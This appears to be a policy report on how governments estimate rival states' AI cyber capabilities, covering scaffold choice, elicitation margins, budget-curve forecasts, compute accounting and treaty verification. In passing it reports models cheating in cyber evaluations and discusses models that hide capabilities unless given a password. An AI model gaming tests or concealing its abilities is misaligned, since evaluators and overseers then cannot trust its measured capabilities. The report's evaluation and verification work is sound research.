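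TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since released the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter model. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, so only evaluators with a cluster of AI chips can test the model, even though its weights are public.

### Arguments over the common scaffold

CAISI held scaffolds and weighted budgets fixed "to ensure comparability". If it had tuned a scaffold for DeepSeek and used a plain one for GPT-5, nobody could tell whether a measured lag came from the models or from the engineers' tuning. Tuning a scaffold for each of the 35 models would take far more work, and the results would still depend on how well CAISI tuned each one.

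Developers and users have reached different conclusions from government testers about the same models. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming "under similar token consumption". Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes an enthusiastic reception in Silicon Valley for a model that could match Opus 4.8 at agent work. CAISI accepted that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight programming model, but the model scored 42 percent on PortBench, compared with 61 for Opus 4.8 and 60 for the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai benefits from a flattering comparison, and early enthusiasm is poor evidence. But people who use a model for work choose scaffolds that suit it, and PortBench covers only one kind of programming.

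UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 is 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models during most of 2025. The estimate for GLM-5.2 depended on the test. It was 4 months on 70 short exercises and 7 months on The Last Ones, a longer exercise in which GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The institute could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to plan over a long run. The difference matters to a rival because a scaffold can help with planning.

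UK AISI thinks its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort at elicitation. On the short exercises, it matched each Chinese model with an American one of similar ability at 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the matches stayed the same with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks. At least in that range, a larger budget raises scores without changing the lag. This supports ranking models under equal conditions, but it also means that a stable lag is weak evidence of how far absolute performance can rise.

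The cost of running different models on the same number of tokens varies widely. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make 71 runs with DeepSeek. The extra runs could make up for a good deal of DeepSeek's lower ability on the short exercises, where each attempt has some chance of success, but they would not help with a step it can never pass. Models might therefore rank quite differently if they were given equal spending instead of equal numbers of tokens.

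A state can also use more than one model. The security blog dualuse's *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and the earlier GLM-5.1 on ten simulated break-ins and found that they succeeded on different ones. Together they matched Claude Opus 4.7. This is only suggestive, because ten scenarios are few and the pair had twice the token budget of either model alone. But CAISI ranks models one at a time, so its method cannot detect such a gain.

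### Chinese tests of American models, and joint exercises

The leading American models are closed, so without the developers' cooperation, evaluators in China can test them only through an API, in the form the public gets. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, publishes risk comparisons of American and Chinese models.

The American models that a Chinese agency can test have filters, which can make them noticeably weaker than the versions CAISI tests. If the agency compared their scores with those of downloaded Chinese models, it would underestimate the American lead in the areas where that lead matters most. The American government may be able to use the same models without the filters.

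Testing a rival's models would also cost China more. At the prices above, a Chinese evaluator would spend about $850 on ten range runs with Opus 4.6, while an American or British one could do the same with DeepSeek V4 Pro for $12. A government could easily afford either, but the difference grows with every additional scaffold and attempt.

Britain also tests American models. UK AISI says it has worked with its American counterpart since 2024 to test OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the two institutes ran the American models with system-level safeguards off. A foreign government with a developer's consent and help can therefore learn more about a closed model than a rival government can through the public API.

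Some governments also test the same systems together. In July 2025 the international network of AI institutes reported on a joint exercise to test AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The institutes wanted to improve their testing methods, not to rank countries. When several institutes run one model on the same tasks, any difference in their scores must come from how they test, including the scaffold they use. These differences help an evaluator judge how far to trust a single laboratory's figures.

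Agreement between institutes would not show that they had found the most a model can do, because they may all use the same kind of scaffold. Inspect is free and widely shared, which makes results easier to compare but also makes the institutes more likely to miss the same capabilities. China is not a member of the network, so the exercises do not give rivals experience of testing each other's systems.

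The shared rules for such work are unfinished. The network's guidance, in Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), excludes tests of agents because they raise further questions, such as how to design the scaffold. It refers readers to other documents for those tests, including a draft by CAISI. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on that draft until March 2026, says consistent practices for AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge.

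### From scores to claims about a country

The published tests support two kinds of claim. The first is a ranking under equal conditions. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro does worse than Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting flaws when both have a plain scaffold and the same number of tokens. The second is a minimum level of capability, such as the one Kimi K3 showed by carrying out a complete attack on a simulated network. Someone has to read the records of the run to support this second kind of claim, because UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

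Both kinds of claim apply only to models that a company has released, but public discussion tends to treat them as claims about countries. The Center for a New American Security puts China 3 to 12 months behind, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) raises the possibility of a nine-month gap. CAISI labels its chart more carefully, as a comparison of each country's most capable publicly released models. If a Chinese company or ministry has an unreleased model or a much better scaffold, the chart will not show it. The chart also leaves out American companies' internal models, which are ahead of their products, so a lag measured on released models could overstate or understate the lag between the two countries' internal systems.

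In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. The warning is more about hidden weaknesses and biases that affect American users than about hidden strength, but a benchmark score shows neither.

Tests on downloaded weights also depend on the rival continuing to release them. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that policy analysts think China may soon change its rules on open-weight releases as its models approach the frontier. If Beijing restricted releases, CAISI would have to test future Chinese models as it tested Kimi K3 or as Chinese groups test American ones, with fewer benchmarks and without control of the weights. The most capable models would probably be withheld first.

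## Estimating how much a test has missed

A government that tests a rival's released models with its own scaffold and budget gets a floor on what those models can do. To get a ceiling, it has to estimate g, the most that the rival's scaffolds, tools, assets and budget could add to the measured score. Researchers and companies have developed several ways to make such estimates, mostly for developers testing their own models. All of them depend on assumptions about what the evaluator did not try.

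### Adding a safety margin

The simplest method is to add a margin to the score and treat the total as the ceiling. METR (2024) wrote an example protocol on these lines for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. Its tasks come in seven levels, from a few minutes of human work at the lowest to 64 hours or more at the highest, and each level's tasks take about four times as long as those below. The evaluator adds up the average success rates at all levels to get a total, L, and converts it to a time horizon in hours:

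H = 4^L / 60.

Suppose a model completes 100, 94, 80, 50 and 10 percent of the tasks at the five lowest levels and none above them. L is then 3.34 and the horizon is about 1.7 hours. If the evaluator thinks better elicitation could raise the last two success rates by 25 percentage points each, L becomes 3.84 and the horizon doubles to 3.4 hours. The evaluator then compares the adjusted figure with the threshold that would be dangerous.

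METR ran its GPT-4 experiments partly to find out how big the margin should be. OpenAI's post-training had added 26 points, and METR's own improvements added 8. METR warned that the gains might be larger on dangerous tasks, since OpenAI had probably optimised its models less for those. The only bound METR was willing to state was for models with a horizon under one hour, which it thought unlikely to pose more than a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe. AISI has since measured horizons of many hours, so that bound no longer covers the leading models.

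METR also set the token budget for each attempt at no less than twice what it would cost to have a person do the work. For a 40-hour job at $100 an hour, that is at least $8,000, far more than many software benchmarks allow.

An evaluator can get a more specific margin by reading the records of failed runs. Under METR's elicitation guidelines, the evaluator counts a failure as a success if its cause is "spurious", such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, because a small fix would remove the cause. A failure with no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, still counts as a failure. Some failures are easy to fix on one task, but the fix worsens performance on others, as when a model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. The evaluator may count these as successes or try to fix them on practice tasks.

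If a model completes 22 of 100 tasks and fails 15 for spurious reasons and 20 because of such trade-offs, its adjusted score is at most 57. METR called the guidelines informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

Under the guidelines, evaluators must also declare that they believe the margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the result, and somebody later compares the projection with what the model turned out to do, since there is no other way to tell whether the margin was good.

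### What the EU code and company frameworks require

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* makes the margin a commitment. It is part of a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15 of them.

A company that signs must apply a safety margin when it decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin has to allow for capability gains after the test, inadequate elicitation and how accurate similar assessments have been. The chapter doesn't say how large the margin should be.

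The requirements for the tests themselves are more concrete. Elicitation must be at least state of the art, match what the relevant misusers could manage, and use scaffolds and tools like those the model will have in practice. Evaluators must have enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, whereas CAISI completed its whole assessment of GLM-5.2 within 22 calendar days of the model's release.

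The code is voluntary, and the Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the rules behind it only on August 2, 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Some companies had already adopted parts of this practice. The institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reports with the code's elicitation rules. It lists practices including flexible token limits in cyber tests and results for five attempts in tests related to weapons of mass destruction.

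OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities "rather than a ceiling". It too calls for appropriate margins without giving a size, but it describes one way OpenAI has applied them, by treating models as having crossed a danger threshold when the company could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

OpenAI used this rule on Astra before the model's release. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework defines that level partly by what a model can do with tools, so testing the model alone could not have settled the question. GPT-6 Astra later succeeded against AISI's hardest simulated network, which suggests that the caution was justified.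 By then OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Under the rule, an evaluator only has to decide whether the evidence excludes a particular capability and doesn't need to estimate g. But weak evidence leads to many false alarms.

### Forecasting later gains

Scaffolds and tools keep improving after a model's release, so a margin that is adequate today may be too small in a year. Eli and Joel, working for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, looked for a trend over time in the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues had collected. They got only very rough estimates and concluded that the existing data were insufficient.

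They wanted to run experiments to learn how well different enhancements combine. Two techniques that are each worth five times the training compute could together be worth 25 times if they fix different failures, or little more than five if they fix the same ones. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the first case equals two years of progress and the second about one. They also wanted to measure dangerous capabilities directly, since a gain in average performance may not carry over to them.

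In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast benchmark scores. They fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, and then an S-shaped curve from that rating to the benchmark score. When they tested the method on older models, its typical error for those at the frontier was about 9.5 points.

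"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicts that agents will solve 54 percent of SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 with low elicitation and 87 percent with high elicitation. The low forecast is based on runs of 17 models in a simple scaffold with three tools and at most 2 million tokens. The high forecast adds the best results from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the benchmark in the simple scaffold and 62.2 percent in the best public one.

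Using a plain scaffold, CAISI has since measured 79 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That is 25 points above the low forecast and 8 below the high one. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out advances in inference scaling and might be too conservative. An evaluator who took the low forecast as the likely result of a plain test would have been wrong by nearly as much as the elicitation gap.

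On Cybench, the two forecasts were only 11 points apart, at 55 and 66 percent. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because people had put far less work into getting good scores on it. A small gap between plain and elaborate scaffolds may therefore mean only that few engineers have tried to build better ones.

Even a well-measured gap gives different ceilings depending on how the evaluator applies it to another model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap was 29 points, or a factor of 3.3 in the odds of success, and one model's gap isn't enough to determine whether to add the points or multiply the odds. For a model that scores 5 percent in the simple scaffold, adding 29 points gives a ceiling of 34 percent, while multiplying the odds by 3.3 gives 15 percent. For a model that scores 80 percent, adding the points gives an impossible 109 percent, while multiplying the odds gives 93 percent.

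### Extending a budget curve

Goemans and colleagues think inference gains are the most promising gains to forecast, because researchers have found scaling laws for them. An evaluator could run a model at small budgets, fit a curve to the scores and use it to estimate the score at a budget too expensive to test. AISI is developing methods for this but still lists as an open question whether results at small budgets can be used to predict results at large ones.

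Take invented results for a model on 100 tasks. It scores 8 percent with 100,000 tokens per task, 20 percent with 1 million and 32 percent with 10 million, and the evaluator wants to know its score with 1 billion. The points lie on a straight line that rises by 12 points with each tenfold increase:

score = 20 + 12 × log₁₀(tokens / 1 million).

At 1 billion tokens, this gives 20 + 12 × 3 = 56 percent.

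Two other curves fit nearly as well. On the first, each tenfold increase adds three quarters as much to the score as the previous one, so the score levels off at 62 percent. The second is S-shaped, and each tenfold increase multiplies the odds of success by about 2.3. The table shows percentage scores.

| Tokens per task | Measured | Flattening curve | Straight line | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
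| 100,000 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 million | 20 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| 10 million | 32 | 31 | 32 | 34 |
| 100 million | not tested | 39 | 44 | 54 |
| 1 billion | not tested | 45 | 56 | 73 |

Every curve comes within about 2 points of each measured score, and with 100 tasks chance alone can easily move a score by 4. Yet their predictions for 1 billion tokens span 28 points. Another test at 100 million tokens would probably distinguish the flattening curve from the S-shaped one, but might not distinguish either from the straight line. Real curves also differ in shape. On AISI's short cyber exercises, scores kept rising with the logarithm of the budget, while on HealthBench every model's scores levelled off early.

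In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) describes straight lines on a logarithmic scale and power laws as common patterns, but adds that some kinds of task may follow no consistent pattern. It also says that a model told its budget may plan differently, as a person does when given a week for a job instead of a day. Results from runs with small budgets would then lie on a different curve from those of a rival's system planning for a billion tokens. METR does not know how large this effect is in practice.

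Developers could reduce this guesswork for outsiders by publishing more points. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Noam Brown proposes that evaluators report performance as a curve over computing power, because a single number hides trends that matter for safety. He also wants companies' preparedness frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. With several published points, a reader could at least see whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. But the invented example also had several points, and its curves still gave different values for the next two.

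### What a given actor could achieve

These methods all try to estimate a single maximum for a model. Goemans and colleagues instead propose asking what an actor with given resources can elicit in a given time, which can be tested by experiment. To find out what five criminals with $50,000 and three months could do, an evaluator could hire five engineers of similar skill, give them the same money and time, and record their best result. That result is a fair estimate if the engineers are about as good as the criminals. AISI also uses elicitation experiments to model threat actors, and the EU chapter's rule about matching misusers is based on the same idea.

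An evaluator could repeat the experiment with larger teams and plot the score against effort, as is done with tokens. METR suggested in 2024 that researchers look for such scaling laws. Existing tests would fall at the low end of the curve. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study, and less on the others.

An estimate of how much a test has missed also goes out of date, since a technique that took a team three months to discover may be free to download a year later. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that developers watch leaderboards and code-sharing sites and retest their released models when new techniques appear.

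They also discuss the objection to their approach that the base model still limits what any scaffold or budget can achieve. Big Sleep and other well-known successes used models at or near the frontier. They reply that cheap improvements let more actors reach dangerous capabilities, even if the highest attainable level still depends on the best models.

That reply is adequate for a company worried about criminals, but it is little help to a government that wants to know the most a rival state can do, because it leaves open whether the base model determines that limit. If the base model does, testing the weights might be enough.

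The base model matters a great deal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on catastrophic risks from AI, reviews the evidence in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. Models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget, and larger models gain more per token on long, hard tasks. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference to match the other's performance.

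The base model strongly influences the score, but this doesn't establish an upper limit. At MIRI's rate, a hundredfold increase in inference budget makes up for 27 times less training compute. Goemans and colleagues themselves cite a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters that performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini once it could repeatedly combine its own candidate answers. To use the base model as a ceiling, an evaluator would have to know how well it can perform with the best scaffold and budget, which is the original problem. The objection gives a good reason to expect better models to stay ahead under similar conditions, but it doesn't provide a value for g.

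### When the actor is a rival state

An evaluator cannot match a large state's engineers, chips and secret files, and may not know how many of each the state has. A government can come closest by having its own best engineers work on the rival's weights and assuming that the rival's engineers are not much better. Otherwise it has to make conditional estimates. If the rival in the invented example could use anywhere from 100 million to 10 billion tokens per task, the three curves would put its score between 39 and 86 percent. A limit on the rival's total computing power would narrow the range of token budgets, but the evaluator would still have to find out which curve applies.

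Extending a budget curve is less affected by secrecy than the other methods above, because the evaluator needs only access to the model and an estimate of the rival's budget. But the result applies only to the scaffold and tools used in the test. A rival with a better answer checker could gain more from each increase in budget, and the evaluator couldn't detect this from the low-budget runs.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for safety margins. A company can watch what customers do with its model and correct a margin that was too small, but a ministry won't see the rival's best results. The ministry could practise on the rival's open-weight models by recording a projected ceiling at each release and comparing it with the best public results a year later. However, being able to predict what public methods will achieve may not mean it can do the same for secret ones.

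Sorting failures has a similar problem. The failures METR classes as having no obvious fix include those caused by missing facts about a particular task and those that would require tools that take a lot of work to build. A state may have the facts in its archives and the engineers to build the tools. METR designed its rules for "moderate" elicitation effort, so in the example above, 57 of 100 would be an upper limit for a modest team but not for a state.

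High-elicitation forecasts are still useful for estimating the least a state can do with a model. A competent state can copy any public scaffold, so it can probably at least match the best public results with the same model. Comparisons between models are also more reliable than predictions of their scores. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga, covering 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the ranking of the models stable. A secret scaffold might still change the ranking, especially if the state had trained its model to use it.

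OpenAI's rule of assuming any capability that it cannot rule out is the approach least affected by a rival's secrecy, because it can be applied without knowing the rival's methods. But a false alarm has different consequences for a government than for a company. A company delays a product or adds safeguards that it didn't need, whereas a government may speed up its own programme, and the rival may then do the same. The rule suits decisions such as repairing the software in power stations, which is worth doing whether or not the rival can break in. It doesn't suit accusing the rival of breaking an agreed limit on capabilities, because that requires evidence that the rival has crossed the limit, not just a failure to rule it out.

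## Inspecting the system and accounting for its computing power

If a rival state agreed to inspection, inspectors could look beyond the model file to examine its scaffolds, count its chips and question its engineers. Most proposals for such inspections are meant to enforce limits on AI development, not to measure capability. But an evaluator could use the same access to learn something about the rival's scaffold (S), tools (T), restricted assets (A) and inference budget (B).

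### Proving which model ran

Scher and Thiergart argue that in a test between rivals, the evaluator must have the right model, both sides must be able to protect their secrets, and the test must measure what it is supposed to measure. They consider the first two problems nearly solved in theory, at least for basic evaluations.

The usual solution combines an enclave with a hash. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from whoever operates the machine. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one number in the file changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. During the test, the enclave computes a hash of the weights and the code that runs them, then signs it with a secret key stored in the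 chip. It repeats this when the model is in use. If the strings match, the inspector knows the same model ran both times, without seeing the weights.

Existing chips may not be secure enough for this. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart noted that NVIDIA's enclaves worked on only one chip at a time and that the company had not designed them to resist advanced physical attacks. A state that owns the machines can take its time attacking them. Cruder substitutes include having inspectors watch the test, or repeating it later through an API to see whether the results agree. The developer has to take part in any of these, but the evaluator doesn't have to rely on its honesty.

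Making sure that a test measures what the system can do is much harder. Scher and Thiergart say a verification system would need, among other things, proof of sufficient elicitation, but that this may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI. Inspectors can only use hashes to compare files that exist, and the rival's best scaffold may not exist yet.

### Extending the hash to the scaffold

A scaffold is a set of files, so it can be hashed. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes that states report hashes of their model weights, their scaffolds, and everything else they use for elicitation and inference. Under the proposal, only approved systems could run, even inside the developer's own organisation.

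*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes a neutral data centre that both states would build and monitor, where each could run programs on the other's data without seeing it. A rival could load its model weights, scaffold and tools there. Hashes would show that these were the declared versions, and only the scores would leave the data centre. If the rival also loaded its archive, the test would include restricted assets.

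Testing the complete declared system would be much better than testing the bare model, and it would even defeat some kinds of concealment. Harack and colleagues discuss models that hide their best capabilities unless the prompt contains a password. If the working scaffold supplies the password, a test of the complete system will include it.

But the test covers only what the state declares, and a state that wants to look weak will declare a mediocre scaffold and keep a better one elsewhere. Scaffolds are easy to hide because they are small. A scaffold with 10,000 lines of 40 characters each takes up 400 kilobytes, while the weights of Kimi K3 take up 2.8 terabytes, about 7 million times as much. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* discusses limiting the traffic in and out of each server rack to about 100 kilobytes a second. At that speed, copying the scaffold out of a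 rack would take four seconds, and copying Kimi K3's weights would take almost eleven months.

A scaffold doesn't need AI chips, so it can run on an ordinary computer in another building and send text to the model. Even an honest state would have trouble keeping its declarations up to date, because every edit to a scaffold changes its hash, and an automatic search can produce dozens of versions in one run.

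An undeclared scaffold leaves traces, because its prompts have to reach the model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would hash all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The inspector would receive only the hashes, while the state kept the text. Later the inspector could pick hashes at random, and the state would have to produce the matching text for checks in a secure facility. The device is still a design, though a demonstration version might take a small team no more than a few months to build.

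The facility would then have to recognise when a prompt came from an undeclared scaffold. The draft on low-trust verification treats using an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to catch. An undeclared scaffold is hard to catch for much the same reason, since it runs on approved weights and its prompts may look like ordinary ones.

Harack and colleagues describe a related problem, which they call aggregate models. A state could connect several smaller models into one large system, and an evaluator who tested each model separately might not learn how they fit together. They suggest strict declarations about how data and instructions pass between models, but they don't know how tests would detect a false declaration.

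### What a limit on total computing would limit

In compute accounting, inspectors estimate how much computing a state's AI chips could have done, then subtract the declared uses they have checked. The remainder is the most computing the state could have used in secret at the sites inspectors know about.

Suppose a state has 100,000 AI chips, each producing 1,000 tokens a second. In a day they produce

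100,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 trillion tokens,

enough for about 86,000 runs of 100 million tokens, the budget that AISI allowed on its simulated company network. One such run takes 28 hours of a single chip's time.

These figures could be wrong by a factor of more than ten in either direction. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that Google processed about 480 trillion tokens a month with computing power equal to some 3 million NVIDIA H100 chips. At that rate, 62 tokens a second per chip, the 86,000 runs would fall to 5,300, although Google's chips were also doing other work. The number of runs could also be higher, because AISI counts reread text in full. If CAISI's weights reflect the computing actually needed, a typical run could use a twentieth or less of the computing assumed here.

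An accounting system explains most of this capacity but never all of it. The table applies several possible unexplained shares to the 86,000 runs.

| Unexplained share | Where the figure comes from | Secret runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | typical error in past intelligence estimates of hidden military assets | 13,000 |
| 5 percent | a proposed target for accounting systems | 4,300 |
| 0.1 percent | an amount of misreporting that random checks could usually detect | 86 |
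| 0.0012 percent | enough for a single run | 1 |

Even if inspectors accounted for 95 percent of the state's computing power, which would be a good result, the remaining 5 percent would allow 4,300 attempts a day at breaking into one network. Accounting is much more effective at limiting how many tasks the state can take on. Searching a million programs for flaws, with 100 runs for each, would take just over three years on all of the state's chips and 63 years on the unexplained 5 percent.

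The remainder can also supply N, but not p, in the earlier bound of N × p. With 5 percent unexplained, the state could make 1.6 million secret attempts in a year. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of success, the bound would exceed 100 percent and be useless. With 0.1 percent unexplained, the bound would be about 3 percent.

A limit on each task would be more useful to an evaluator. Under Harack and colleagues' scheme, a state would file an "inference plan" that could specify the model, the hardware, and the number of tokens and rounds of reasoning, and inspectors would check a random sample of the work against it. But a limit on each request wouldn't limit a task, because a scaffold can divide a task into thousands of requests. Meyerson and colleagues' scaffold made at least a million short model calls to solve one puzzle. Harack and colleagues also mention limits for each user, which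 would require a reliable way to identify users. Even then, hundreds of accounts in an intelligence agency may be working on the same target.

### How well anyone can account for inference

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to check what a state's AI chips are doing. One uses security features built into the chips to keep records of their work. Another taps the cables between chips and compares the traffic with the declared uses. A third repeats samples of the declared work and uses sensors such as power meters to estimate whether the declarations cover everything the chips did. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

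Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified, but they expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors. They limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so that inspections don't intrude on smaller users. A 28-hour job on one chip is far below that scale.

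*Beyond Training* (2026) rates the readiness of twenty mechanisms for governing inference. It classes counting the tokens for each request as deployable now, and proof from an enclave that a particular model ran as near-term. It classes zero-knowledge proofs, which would show mathematically that a computation produced a given output without revealing the data, as still needing research, and power monitoring of inference as speculative. Token counting draws on billing data, which a company's regulator can probably trust more than a rival state can.

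One advantage of power meters is that inspectors can install their own. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements from NVIDIA A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computation a perfect meter would fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity, which is possible because the chips can exceed their declared capacity. That is an upper bound and may not be achievable, but they constructed a schedule that hid at least 41 percent. With the fullest access they considered, including the ability to repeat the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9 percent. Taken at face value, 5.9 percent of the example's capacity is still about 5,100 runs a day.

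Electrical measurements are much better at telling one kind of work from another. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current a chip drew over 23.4 hours and trained a detector only on idling and declared inference. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even when the training was disguised. But a rival that runs a permitted model in a secret scaffold is doing inference, which this detector is meant to accept. The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitoring 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, though a single alarm is a poor basis for estimating the rate.

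Random checks of recorded traffic have a more predictable error, because the chance of finding a false record follows the same formula as the chance of success in repeated attempts. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 checks, which have a 96 percent chance of detecting 0.1 percent misreporting. In the worked example, that amount of misreporting would hide 86 runs a day. If the state hid only one run, 3,200 checks would have less than a 4 percent chance of finding it. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 259,000 checks a day. Harack and colleagues note that most existing methods for verifying inference are many times slower than the inference itself, so inspectors can't simply check everything.

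The 95 percent target comes from *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, whose author knew of no prototype that had reached it. In a later note, the author was more optimistic and expected prototypes of some of the necessary methods within months. The target was designed to stop secret training, which needs a lot of computing power for a long time. It would have to be thousands of times stricter to limit what a state can do with one important task.

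All of these methods assume that the inspectors know where the chips are, so even perfect accounting at declared sites would leave out chips at secret ones. Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared data centres out of their design, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says it is hard to know whether a government has diverted 5 percent of its country's chips to secret sites.

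### Treaties that limit training

Most rules based on computing power count only what developers use in training. Parts of the EU's AI Act apply to models trained with at least 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic), and California's law uses a threshold of 10^26. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. That is within the wide range of exchange rates given earlier, if the gains don't level off first.

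If a task ordinarily gets 1 million tokens, 10,000 times that budget is 10 billion tokens. The 100,000 chips in the worked example could run 864 tasks of that size a day. Ord expects the threat to appear first in a few important tasks, where an actor might pay for 100,000 times the usual inference.

Ord doesn't recommend abandoning the thresholds, since the most capable models are still likely to be those trained with the most computing. Regulators could set a lower threshold for models that have had further training to use large inference budgets, or they could judge models by tests that allow such budgets. Both changes would help a regulator with access to the models. A foreign evaluator also has the problem that inference, unlike training, can easily take place in many small data centres.

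*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents an example treaty based on such thresholds, drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor training above 10^22. For comparison, DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train R1. States would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth) in monitored facilities.

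Inference with existing models would remain legal under the treaty. Scher and colleagues write that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. They want the treaty to take effect before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone. It may already be too late for that in the case of cyberattacks, since OpenAI could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra.

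The 16-chip limit restricts training much more than inference. Sixteen chips are far too few to train a leading model, but at the speed assumed above, they would produce about 1.4 billion tokens a day. That is enough for 14 secret runs of 100 million tokens each day, or one 10-billion-token task a week. Memory is a tighter constraint. Sixteen H100s can hold about 1.3 terabytes, which is too little for the 2.8-terabyte version of Kimi K3's weights but ample for smaller open-weight models.

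The treaty restricts research that could produce better methods. Scher and colleagues warn that a discovery that made much better use of inference or fine-tuning could undermine the agreement with little notice. Inspectors would therefore check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, and treat a new method as evidence of forbidden research. The treaty would also rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect the research itself. Scher and colleagues think this is practical partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

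That reasoning doesn't apply to scaffolds. Many more people can write one, and in Lee and colleagues' experiments, Claude Code wrote scaffolds that often outperformed the best human designs. A ban on scaffold research would have to cover almost everyone who programs with an AI model.

### Inspectors, informants and spies

People can report things that sensors don't measure. For example, an engineer can report which scaffold a ministry really uses, and an archivist can report whether a model can search the secret files. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively ready to use because they don't need new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

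Suppose each person who knows about a secret AI project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A training project with 1,000 staff will almost certainly have an informant within a year. If the project is a scaffold written by five engineers, the chance is about 5 percent. People's decisions aren't independent, and a state can choose its five most loyal engineers, so the real chance may be lower.

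Inspectors can watch a test, count chips and look at code. Scher and Thiergart suggest inspectors could live on site and have limited contact with their own country, making it harder for them to pass on secrets. Even a willing host may hold back a lot, as METR found when it assessed Anthropic's research from inside the company. Harack and colleagues think states could set up inspections and interviews fairly quickly, but that these are too unreliable to support an agreement by themselves.

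Intelligence agencies can work without the rival's permission. Scher and Thiergart expect that agencies could judge the approximate capability of widely used systems by observing the economy and the state of automation, or by using the systems themselves. They make an exception for AI development and cyber operations, two of the uses a government would most want to know about, because these may be hard to detect.

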